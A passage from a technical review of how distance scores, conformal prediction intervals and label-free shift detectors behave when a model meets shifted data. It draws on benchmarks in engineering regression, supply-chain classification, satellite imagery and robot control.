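| ConvNeXt-B | 0.525 | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, the distances predicted misclassification no better than chance. Every image in a set had undergone the same kind of shift, so knowing that an image was unfamiliar did not help predict whether the network had misclassified it.

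Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and the network's confidence already reflects them. It then measures the distance from a new picture to the 100th-nearest training picture of the predicted class, using only training pictures that the network classified correctly. If the network labels a picture "dog", the distance is therefore small only if the picture resembles training pictures of dogs in the remaining directions, rather than the training data in general.

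CANARY converts distance to the training data and the model's confidence to percentiles, then combines their logarithms with a weight chosen on unshifted data. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons, and the largest loss was 0.0002. But the gains were small, and on ViT-B/16 the average AUROC rose by 0.0008. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot detect a picture that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

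Adding distance to confidence can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 unshifted images, of which it misclassified 708. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.923 for confidence, 0.822 for distance to the centre of the predicted class, and 0.881 for a combination of confidence, distance and entropy. Among the 5,000 images that each score ranked as most reliable, there were 8 errors for confidence, 34 for the combination and 48 for distance.

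Gogulapati suggests that combining the scores with logistic regression may have caused the poor result. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an error, while CANARY sets its weight to rank errors well and can give the distance very little influence. The experiment used a single training run and a simple distance, and did not test distribution shift.

For robots, the outcome of interest is whether the whole task fails. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) reports 6,000 simulated attempts by a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The attempts covered 12 shifts that moved objects, changed their appearance or altered the surroundings. One warning score was the distance from the model's features to clusters of features from successful attempts. Its AUROC for task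 failure ranged from 0.362 to 0.948, depending on the shift. A value below 0.5 means that failed attempts tended to be closer to those clusters than successful ones.

A second novelty score comes from random network distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one on familiar features and uses the imitation error as the warning. Its AUROC averaged 0.736 and ranged from 0.542 to 0.968. Lee and Har's own method makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the planned movements change, without comparing inputs to training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.866.

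On a real robot arm, however, random network distillation did best. Lee and Har trained the arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. Over 50 attempts, 20 of which failed, the AUROC was 0.948 for distillation and 0.862 for their own method. They suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely correlated when a robot has only one simple task.

### Ranking errors and bounding them

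A distance that ranks errors well doesn't bound their size, but ranking is enough for some decisions. An engineer who can run only 20 simulations can use them to check the 20 predictions farthest from the training data. Deciding whether a prediction is accurate enough to use requires knowing how large the error might be, which takes labelled data. In Gogulapati's test, a score that ranked errors well allowed more predictions to be accepted with the same number of labels. With 1,000 labelled pictures, the confidence score could guarantee statistically an error rate of at most 5% while accepting 84.8% of the test pictures, compared with 62.0% for the distance score. With only 250 labelled pictures, no distance threshold gave that guarantee. The guarantee covers only pictures from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

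Averaging can make distance look more informative about single errors than it is. *CaliPPer* (2026), which deals with models of molecular binding, groups test cases by distance, correlates each group's average distance with its average performance, and fits a line whose slope gives the rate at which performance declines. This works for describing a trend. But suppose the random variation in single errors is three times as large as the variation that distance explains. The correlation for single cases, which an engineer needs when deciding about one car, is then only 0.32. For ten groups of 100 cases it is about 0.96, because averaging removes most of the randomness.

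### Fitting an error estimate on held-out groups

To turn a distance into an error estimate, an engineer needs labelled cases at many distances. Randomly held-out cases are usually too close to the training data. It is better to hold out whole groups, such as families of cars or classes of chemicals:

1. Hold out one group and train the model on the rest.
2. For each held-out case, record its distance to the remaining training data and its actual error.
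3. Repeat this for every group, and with larger and smaller groups.
4. Fit a curve to the error as a function of distance, usually one that can only rise.
5. For a new input, read the expected error from the curve.

*Ion mobility collision cross-section atlas for known and unknown metabolite annotation* (2020) tested predictions of the apparent size of molecules drifting through a gas, leaving one of five broad chemical classes out of training at a time. The average error was 3.14% for the missing classes and 1.63% for the others. Testing only on familiar classes would therefore have underestimated the error on a new class by about half.

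Meyer and Pebesma used ten groupings for each simulated map, from three large clusters down to single points. They calculated the typical error in each window of ten neighbouring index values and fitted a rising curve to these averages. On one map with clustered samples, the curve explained 82% to 83% of the variation in the averages. But across all 972 maps, the resulting estimates explained only 21% of the variation in the true error inside the area of applicability.

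The curve is also not a bound. If it gives the root-mean-square error and the errors are normally distributed, about a third of them will be larger than the curve. Fitting the 95th percentile instead comes closer to a statistical bound, but needs more held-out cases at each distance.

Such a curve assumes that new inputs are about as hard to predict as held-out ones at the same distance. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing the groups so that the distances during testing match those in use. If the samples are clustered, random splits make the distances too short and the results too optimistic. Holding out large blocks can have the opposite effect. They cite a global map of soil worms for which the model explained 46% of the variation when tested with random splits and 19% with spatial ones.

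Two inputs can be equally far from the training data but not equally hard to predict. For example, one car might have a longer bonnet than the training cars, while another at the same distance has a rear window steep enough for the airflow to separate. A curve that predicts error from distance alone gives both cars the same error. It also cannot account for concept shift, where the correct output for the same input changes.

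Latent distances also have to be rescaled, because the latent space changes each time the engineer retrains the network without a group. A distance of 5 in one space may correspond to 8 in another. The engineer can, for example, divide the distances by the average distance between training points, as in the dissimilarity index. The engineer then has to check that the same rescaled distance corresponds to similar errors across the retrained networks.

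The curve ends at the largest distance among the held-out cases. In Meyer and Pebesma's clustered example, using several groupings extended the curve from an index of 0.50 to 0.79, and they give no estimate beyond that. An engineer with 3,252 Fastbacks can hold out the most unusual ones, but if every Estateback is farther from the training data than those, the curve provides no error estimate for Estatebacks until someone simulates a few.

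## Why intervals that pass calibration lose coverage after a shift

Engineers who want a statistical limit on the error, and not just a typical value, usually take the surrogate's errors on held-out cases and make the interval wide enough to contain most of them. They then measure coverage on other held-out cases, meaning the share whose true value falls inside the interval. If 190 of 200 cars fall inside their 95% intervals, the intervals pass. (With 200 cars, luck typically moves the result by about 1.5 percentage points.)

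As with any test on held-out cases, a pass is evidence only about similar cars, not about next year's designs.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns this practice into a procedure with a proof. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate on one part of the labelled data.
2. Keep n other labelled cases as the calibration set.
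3. Give each calibration case a score, for instance its absolute error |y − f̂(x)|.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new input x, report the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

With 99 calibration cars and α = 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. Using n + 1 instead of n corrects for the size of the sample. With 18 cars, k would be 19, but there is no 19th error, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases.

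The proof is based on how the new car's score, still unknown, ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 cars come from the same source and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true value lies inside the interval exactly when the new score is among the lowest 95, which has a probability of 95%.

This argument needs only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with an old one would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The argument assumes nothing about the surrogate, so the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out. A surrogate that predicted the same drag for every car would get very wide intervals with 95% coverage. This is an advantage over the earlier bounds, which need a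 smoothness constant or a kernel. But a distribution shift breaks exchangeability.

Other scores produce intervals of varying width. One common score divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation, so the interval is wider where that standard deviation is larger. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) starts from predicted low and high values, then moves both outwards by the same amount, or inwards if the original band was too wide. The guarantee still holds for both methods, but the width of their intervals on unfamiliar inputs depends on the underlying model.

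### What a shift does to a 95% interval

Suppose the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a large calibration set, q is then about 1.96. The table shows what happens if the errors change but the engineer keeps the same q.

| Errors in use | Reported interval | Coverage | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ±1.96 | 95% | 5% |
| Standard deviation doubles to 2 | ±1.96 | 67% | 33% |
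| Errors gain a bias of 1 | ±1.96 | 83% | 17% |
| Both | ±1.96 | 61% | 39% |

In the second row, the interval reaches only 0.98 standard deviations to either side (1.96 divided by the new standard deviation), and 67% of a normal distribution lies within that range. In the third row, the interval reaches 0.96 standard deviations from the new average error on one side and 2.96 on the other, and that range contains 83% of the distribution.

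The reported width is the same in every row because q depends only on the old errors. A user would see no change in interval width, and the original coverage check would pass again if rerun.

### Tests on seven engineering problems

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured such losses for 12 methods on seven public data sets. It tested each method on new data from the training distribution, on a mild shift and on a severe one. For five data sets, the severe shift went beyond the training range of one variable, for example from concrete at most 28 days old to older concrete. For the other two, it changed the relation between inputs and outcome, in one case with a new type of fault in aircraft engines and in the other with an air-quality sensor's first winter of use.

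Without a shift, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every data set. Under the severe shifts, the 11 methods that always return an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in quality between these methods, but they could have missed a difference because they used only seven data sets.

Methods based on decision trees failed most clearly. On one data set, the models learned to predict heating needs from buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25% and were tested on buildings at 40%. Two of the models, whose predictions stay constant beyond the training range, predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, while the true average was 25.4. Coverage for the tree methods was between 2% and 4%, with or without conformal calibration. Calibration had widened the intervals by the right amount for predictions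 at 25% glazing, which was too little at 40%.

Gaussian processes had the highest coverage under severe shifts, but the widest intervals. On data on wear in a ship's gas turbine, one version covered every case with intervals twice as wide as the range of true values. Choosing the kernel by its performance on the old data didn't reliably improve coverage. For the conformal Gaussian process, it lowered coverage from 100% to 54% on the turbine data and raised it from 25% to 72% on the building data.

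The air-quality sensor data show that inputs can look normal while coverage falls. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter measurements lay outside the training range. In one run, the methods' intervals covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December. From December to March, the Gaussian process intervals covered only 69% to 74% of hours in each month, and the CQR intervals covered 86% to 93%.

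Exchangeability can also fail because of how the data are split, even if the world has not changed. The engine data contain many measurements from each engine, so when Lawal and colleagues chose calibration rows at random, most engines had rows in both the training and calibration sets. The surrogate had already been trained on those engines, which made its calibration errors too small. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they held out whole engines, and up to 12 points lower for the worst group, while the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower. The data split in the airfoil study may have caused the same problem.

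### Average and local coverage

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage can fall when the mix of cases changes. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of cars and 3 for the other 10%, which have steep rear windows. An interval of ±2.53 covers 95% of all cars, but only 60% of those with steep rear windows, compared with 98.9% of the rest.

If half of next year's designs have steep rear windows, average coverage drops to 79% because this covariate shift makes the badly covered group more common. The physics and the errors within each group stay the same.

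Intervals with 95% coverage at every input would avoid this problem, but no useful method can guarantee them without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees coverage at every input for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input when inputs vary continuously. As with the hidden bump in the earlier triangle example, no calibration car has exactly the same roof angle as the new one, so the data can't rule out very different outcomes at that angle.

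An engineer can get coverage for a few groups chosen in advance by calibrating each group separately, which requires at least 19 labelled cases per group for a 95% interval. This does not help with groups that nobody thought of or that lack data.

Under the mild shifts Lawal and colleagues tested, coverage for most methods was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average. An ensemble of neural networks, for example, covered 91% of all cases but 81% of its worst subgroup. For three of the data sets, the subgroups were ranges of the variable that had shifted, so low coverage in those subgroups shows how the intervals fail as conditions move away from the training data.

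### Weighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs changes, the engineer can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common an input like x is in the new data than in the old. The interval then uses a weighted quantile of the scores. The new case also gets its weight w(x), but its score is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, a 95% interval is infinite, and the method in effect declines to answer.

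Suppose the calibration set contains 95 Fastbacks and 5 Estatebacks, and next year's designs will be 5% Fastbacks and 95% Estatebacks. Each Fastback gets a weight of 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 and each Estateback a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The five Estatebacks account for 95 of the total weight of 100.

The effective sample size measures this concentration:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal. Here it is about 5.5, so the 100 cars provide about as much information as five or six equally weighted ones. A new Estateback adds its own weight of 19, which is 16% of the new total, and its interval is infinite. To get a finite interval at this mix, the engineer would need 380 calibration cars, 19 of them Estatebacks. Those 19 would be enough to calibrate Estatebacks on their own, so weighting saves no simulations here.

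If the calibration set came from a collection without any Estatebacks, the ratio would be infinite for them, and no choice of weights could help. The method also needs the right ratio, which engineers in practice estimate, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that coverage with estimated weights is at least 1 − α minus the average absolute error of the weights. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, a 95% interval is guaranteed only 85% coverage.

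Even with exact weights, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the interval from any single calibration set can miss its coverage target. Guaranteeing coverage for the one set actually drawn is harder. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a density ratio of about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with the largest ratio would be as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

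Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted version of CQR. Under the mild shifts, it gave a usable interval for nearly every case when the effective sample size was above 120. It failed to give one for 26% of cases at a size of 38, 54% at 12 and 76% at 7. On six data sets where the team knew the true density ratio, the failure rate was 28% with the true ratio and 26% with estimated weights, so the main obstacle was the small effective sample rather than errors in the weights.

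On these six data sets, the weighted intervals covered 95% of cases on average and 92% in the worst subgroup, compared with 91% and 83% for ordinary CQR. But the figures for the weighted method include only the cases for which it produced an interval, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult cases.

When the new data lay beyond the training range, the weighted method abstained on 98% of cases, which is right when the calibration set contains nothing comparable. But for older concrete, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

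Weighting can't correct for concept shift, because the weights depend only on the inputs. The weighted method still gave intervals for 63% of cases from the engines with a new fault, and 97% of those intervals contained the true value. For the winter sensor, the figures were 32% and 95%. No theorem guaranteed the coverage in either case.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the loss for any kind of shift. Their method gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and they prove that

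lost coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here Z is the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, Zⁱ is the same list with the new case and the i-th case swapped, and R turns a list of cases into a list of errors. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. The bound depends on the errors rather than the inputs, so a change in an input that doesn't affect the errors adds no loss of coverage.

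For independent cases, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the old and new error distributions. In the example with the doubled standard deviation, d is 0.32, so the bound allows a loss of 54 percentage points, while the actual loss is 28. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. For a fixed interval, changing the distribution of the new case can lower coverage by at most d, here 32 points. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* uses this step in its proof. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which considers only events of the form "the value is at most t". This distance is often much smaller, which generally makes the bound tighter.

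An engineer can't calculate the loss of coverage from any of these limits, because d depends on errors that nobody has measured yet. Barber and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. If the new errors are less spread out than the old ones, the intervals will be too wide.

The bound is most useful for choosing weights when data arrive in sequence. Suppose each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 (in total variation) with each case. The coverage loss is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 2 percentage points. With the same weights, the bound after a sudden change falls gradually, to 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300.

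Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with slightly wider intervals. When they shuffled the measurements into random order, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the original loss came from changes over time. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from the ordinary method. This remedy requires a steady supply of recent true values.

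**An assumed amount of shift.** Another approach, which Cauchois and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to assume a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one and widen the intervals to match. Suppose the engineer assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.03. An interval that covers 98% of the old data then covers at least 95% of new cases. With a limit of 0.05, only an infinite interval guarantees 95% coverage, because 5% of the new errors could be arbitrarily large. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors already moves their distribution by a total variation distance of 0.32. The assumed limit is also as hard to justify as a guessed Lipschitz constant.

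### Adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive

A method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, makes no assumption about the shift. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. In its basic form, the level for the next case is

α_next = α_now + γ · (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last true value fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With a target of α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits, which keeps the long-run violation rate near 5%. Six misses in a row, starting from 0.05, would push the level below zero and make the next interval infinite.

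The method needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. A power company learns by the next day how much electricity its customers used, but an engineer using a surrogate normally gets no outcomes. (A later section covers audits that need only a few outcomes.) The guarantee also holds only on average over time, so violations can cluster right after a sudden change.

### Eight supply-chain models during COVID-19

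The same conditions can affect similar models very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight models that predict details of a company's sales orders, such as the payment terms or the plant that will supply the goods. Lee trained them on orders before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. The models predict classes, so conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of an interval. The target was 90% coverage, and the results are averages over 50 training runs.

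| Predicted detail | Coverage, February–July | Coverage, after July | Loss (points) | Share of most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
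| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Coverage before the shift poorly predicted coverage after it. The payment model's coverage started close to its target and fell the most. In a comparison using only 2018 and 2019 data, no model lost more than 2 points of coverage.

The last column shows the share of each model's total input importance that came from its most important input. Importance is measured with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the inputs. For the three models with the largest coverage losses, this share was about half. Across the eight models, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with coverage loss. Lee attributes this to the other inputs having too little influence to correct the prediction when the most important input takes values the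 model has never seen.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The sales office model also relied heavily on one input but lost almost no coverage, which Lee attributes to a second input whose values stayed fairly stable. The correlation was 0.85 when Lee added eight other data sets, but four of those had no real shift and so could hardly have lost coverage. The correlation was much weaker and not statistically significant for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43).

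Lee also names the order number as the main input for two of the severe cases, but a separate list of those models' inputs doesn't include it. Order numbers would also have been new in the 2019 comparison, when coverage barely fell.

In the three severe cases, the models' predictions became more confident after July, so a user who watched only the confidence would have thought the models were improving. Accuracy also rose, by 11.9 points for the shipping condition model, 4.0 for payment terms and 1.0 for sales group, which doesn't fit well with Lee's conclusion that the models had become confidently wrong.

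The score that Lee used may explain the contradiction. It is the sum of the predicted probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one, and the set includes only classes whose running total doesn't exceed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98. That class alone exceeds the threshold, so the set leaves it out unless the program always includes the top class. Some of the lost coverage could therefore come from confident, correct predictions.

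When Lee used a different score, which adds a penalty for classes beyond the fifth, the coverage loss fell from 73.5 to 10.4 points for sales group and from 79.9 to 35.1 for payment terms. For shipping condition, it rose from 60.4 to 67.8.

Lee also applied three standard tests that compare old and new data without using the true outcomes (explained in the next section). All three raised a shift alarm for all eight models, but the size of the shift they measured had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the lost coverage. The company therefore could not have used the alarms to identify which three models to switch off. One test's eight alarms are also less informative because its threshold was 0.002 instead of the customary 0.1.

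Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 points for shipping condition and 15.5 for payment terms, far from a full recovery. For sales group, it rose only from 0.0% to 2.2%. These results come from a single run, and none was statistically significant after correction for testing three models.

Online adjustment restored much more coverage, between 47.5 and 71.8 points in the severe cases, but it often made the prediction sets too large to be useful. For sales group, the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible classes. Only the shipping condition model remained usable by Lee's standard, with sets containing about 30% of its 45 classes.

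### Confident errors in satellite images

Another common safeguard is to let a model answer only when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. This depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this assumption with 16 image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, on four data sets of satellite and aerial images. They added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

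Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Confidence fell less than accuracy, so almost every model became overconfident. For most types of encoder, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 0.04 on clean pictures. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a classifier's confidence values with a single number fitted on held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that it often fails under even moderate shifts. Lehmann and colleagues got the same result with a number fitted on 400 clean pictures. Under medium cloud, the average gap for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The number was right for clean pictures, just as q in the earlier example was right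 for the old errors.

Discarding the least confident 10% of pictures also stopped helping as the shifts became more severe, and for some of the most overconfident encoders it lowered accuracy slightly. This is partly because discarding 10% of pictures can't raise a low accuracy by much. A model that is right on 15% of pictures can reach at most 16.7%, even if every discarded prediction was wrong. Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A measure of this ranking across the whole data set, on which 0 is ideal, rose from 0.038 on clean pictures to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud.

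Better calibration would not necessarily fix this, because a model can have the right average confidence and still be most confident about the pictures it gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that calibration alone can't fix errors in how confidence ranks predictions.

Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how often the pictures will be cloudy, which has to be estimated before the model is used.

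## Detecting failure without labels

Correcting an interval after a shift usually requires true outcomes, known as labels, and getting each label for a surrogate means running a full simulation. New inputs and predictions take almost no effort to obtain. Several methods try to use these alone to detect whether a model has started to fail, but each requires an assumption about how the outcomes can change.

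### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate on Fastbacks and uses it to predict the drag of 500 Estatebacks. The simulation might agree with every prediction to within 2%, or the air might behave differently behind the steeper rear window, making every prediction 20% too low. The Fastbacks have the same drag in both cases, so the engineer has the same training data, new shapes and predictions. Any procedure that uses only these gives the same answer in both cases, so if it raises an alarm when the predictions are 20% too low, it also raises one when they are accurate. Another 5,000 Estateback shapes wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

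*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without labels, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between inputs and outcomes. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the new inputs also occur in the old data. Another is label shift, in which the outcomes change in frequency but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input.

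Assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift can give different error estimates for the same unlabeled data, and that data alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is right. Suppose a sensor lights up for 90% of faulty parts and 30% of sound ones, half of all parts are faulty, and a model calls a part faulty whenever the light is on. The light is on for 60% of parts, and the model's error is 20%. Later, the light is on for 84% of parts. Under label shift, 90% of parts must now be faulty, and the model's error is 12%. Under covariate shift, 75% of parts with the light on are still faulty, as are 12.5% of those with it off, and the error is 23%.

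*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu et al., 2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets that must cover every class. A label-free method that is valid in both worlds must return larger sets than one of them requires. For the Estatebacks, the interval would have to allow for the larger error even if the surrogate is accurate.

The missing information also appears in a well-known error bound for classifiers, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

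new error ≤ old error + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen type, between how often the two disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. Users can estimate D from inputs alone. λ is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Calculating λ requires labels for the new data, so users normally assume it is small.

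A small D is not evidence that λ is small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example in which old and new inputs alternate. Suppose the old inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all in class 0, and the new inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, all in class 1. For classifiers that split the number line at a threshold, D is only 0.001, but λ is 0.999. A classifier that always predicts class 0 is right about every old input and wrong about every new one. The example still counts as covariate shift, because no input changes its class.

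### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. The kernel test does this with a similarity function κ, such as the Gaussian kernel described earlier. It calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 · average κ(old, new)

If old and new inputs come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.5.

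To find out whether 0.5 is unusually large, the program pools all the inputs, then repeatedly shuffles them, deals them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the test to bacterial gene sequences, gives the formula for the p-value. If 9 of 999 shuffles produce an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why the false-alarm rate is correct for any sample size. If nothing has changed, the pooled inputs are exchangeable, so the original grouping is no more likely than a shuffled one to produce an unusually large MMD.

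The classifier test trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then measures its accuracy on inputs held out from both groups. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues use the same procedure to estimate a quantity related to D. If the groups are equally large and come from the same distribution, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. Flagging a shift when it classifies at least 59 of 100 held-out inputs correctly gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

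The false alarm rate applies to each test separately, so an engineer who tests a new batch every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

Both tests also detect harmless shifts, which is a bigger problem. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the MMD can distinguish any two distributions if its kernel is characteristic. Given enough data, the test will therefore detect a difference of any size. A comparison of averages has the same problem. Suppose the average roof height rises by 0.05 standard deviations without making the surrogate less accurate. With 100 old and 100 new cars, a test at the 5% level detects the rise about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no shift. With 10,000 of each, it detects the rise about 94% of the time.

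*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports four real examples, including bank marketing and credit default data, in which the shift had little effect on a model's accuracy. Five standard detectors, including MMD, nearest-neighbour distance and confidence, still detected the shift with an AUROC of at least 0.9, as did the paper's own detector, which is meant for harmful shifts. The paper explains that accuracy depends only on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes. An accurate model is right about most inputs, so the mix of those inputs can change a great deal without affecting accuracy. Tests for shift also raised an alarm for all eight supply-chain models in Lee's study, including the one that lost almost no coverage.

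The tests can also miss a harmful shift, especially if they compare features instead of raw inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) points out that different input distributions can produce the same features, in which case no test on those features can distinguish the distributions.

After an alarm, the engineer still has to find out how the shift affects the model's performance. Suppose the recorded lengths of new cars are 10% greater than before. The cars may really be longer, or a script may have converted the units wrongly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known labels, then measures the model's performance. For the script error, this would mean increasing the recorded lengths of old cars by 10% and checking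 how much the surrogate's error grows. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the performance estimates. But the old data have to contain cars like the new ones, so the method can't show how the surrogate performs on Estatebacks if nobody has simulated any.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence offers a more direct estimate of its error. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, has three steps:

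1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out old data. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of these cases fall below. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Count the new cases with a confidence below 0.7. If they make up 25% of the total, the estimated error is 25%.

The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold keeps matching the share of errors after the distribution shifts, but it doesn't require a confidence of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being right.

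The table shows, in percentage points, how far three estimates were from the true accuracy on average. The first uses the classifier's average confidence, and the second uses how often two networks that differ only in the randomness of their training disagree. All confidence values were temperature-scaled.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
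| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, unfamiliar subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 11 and 18 points in the last two. In those rows, the classes stayed the same but contained subgroups missing from the training data, as when a class of cars includes a new body style.

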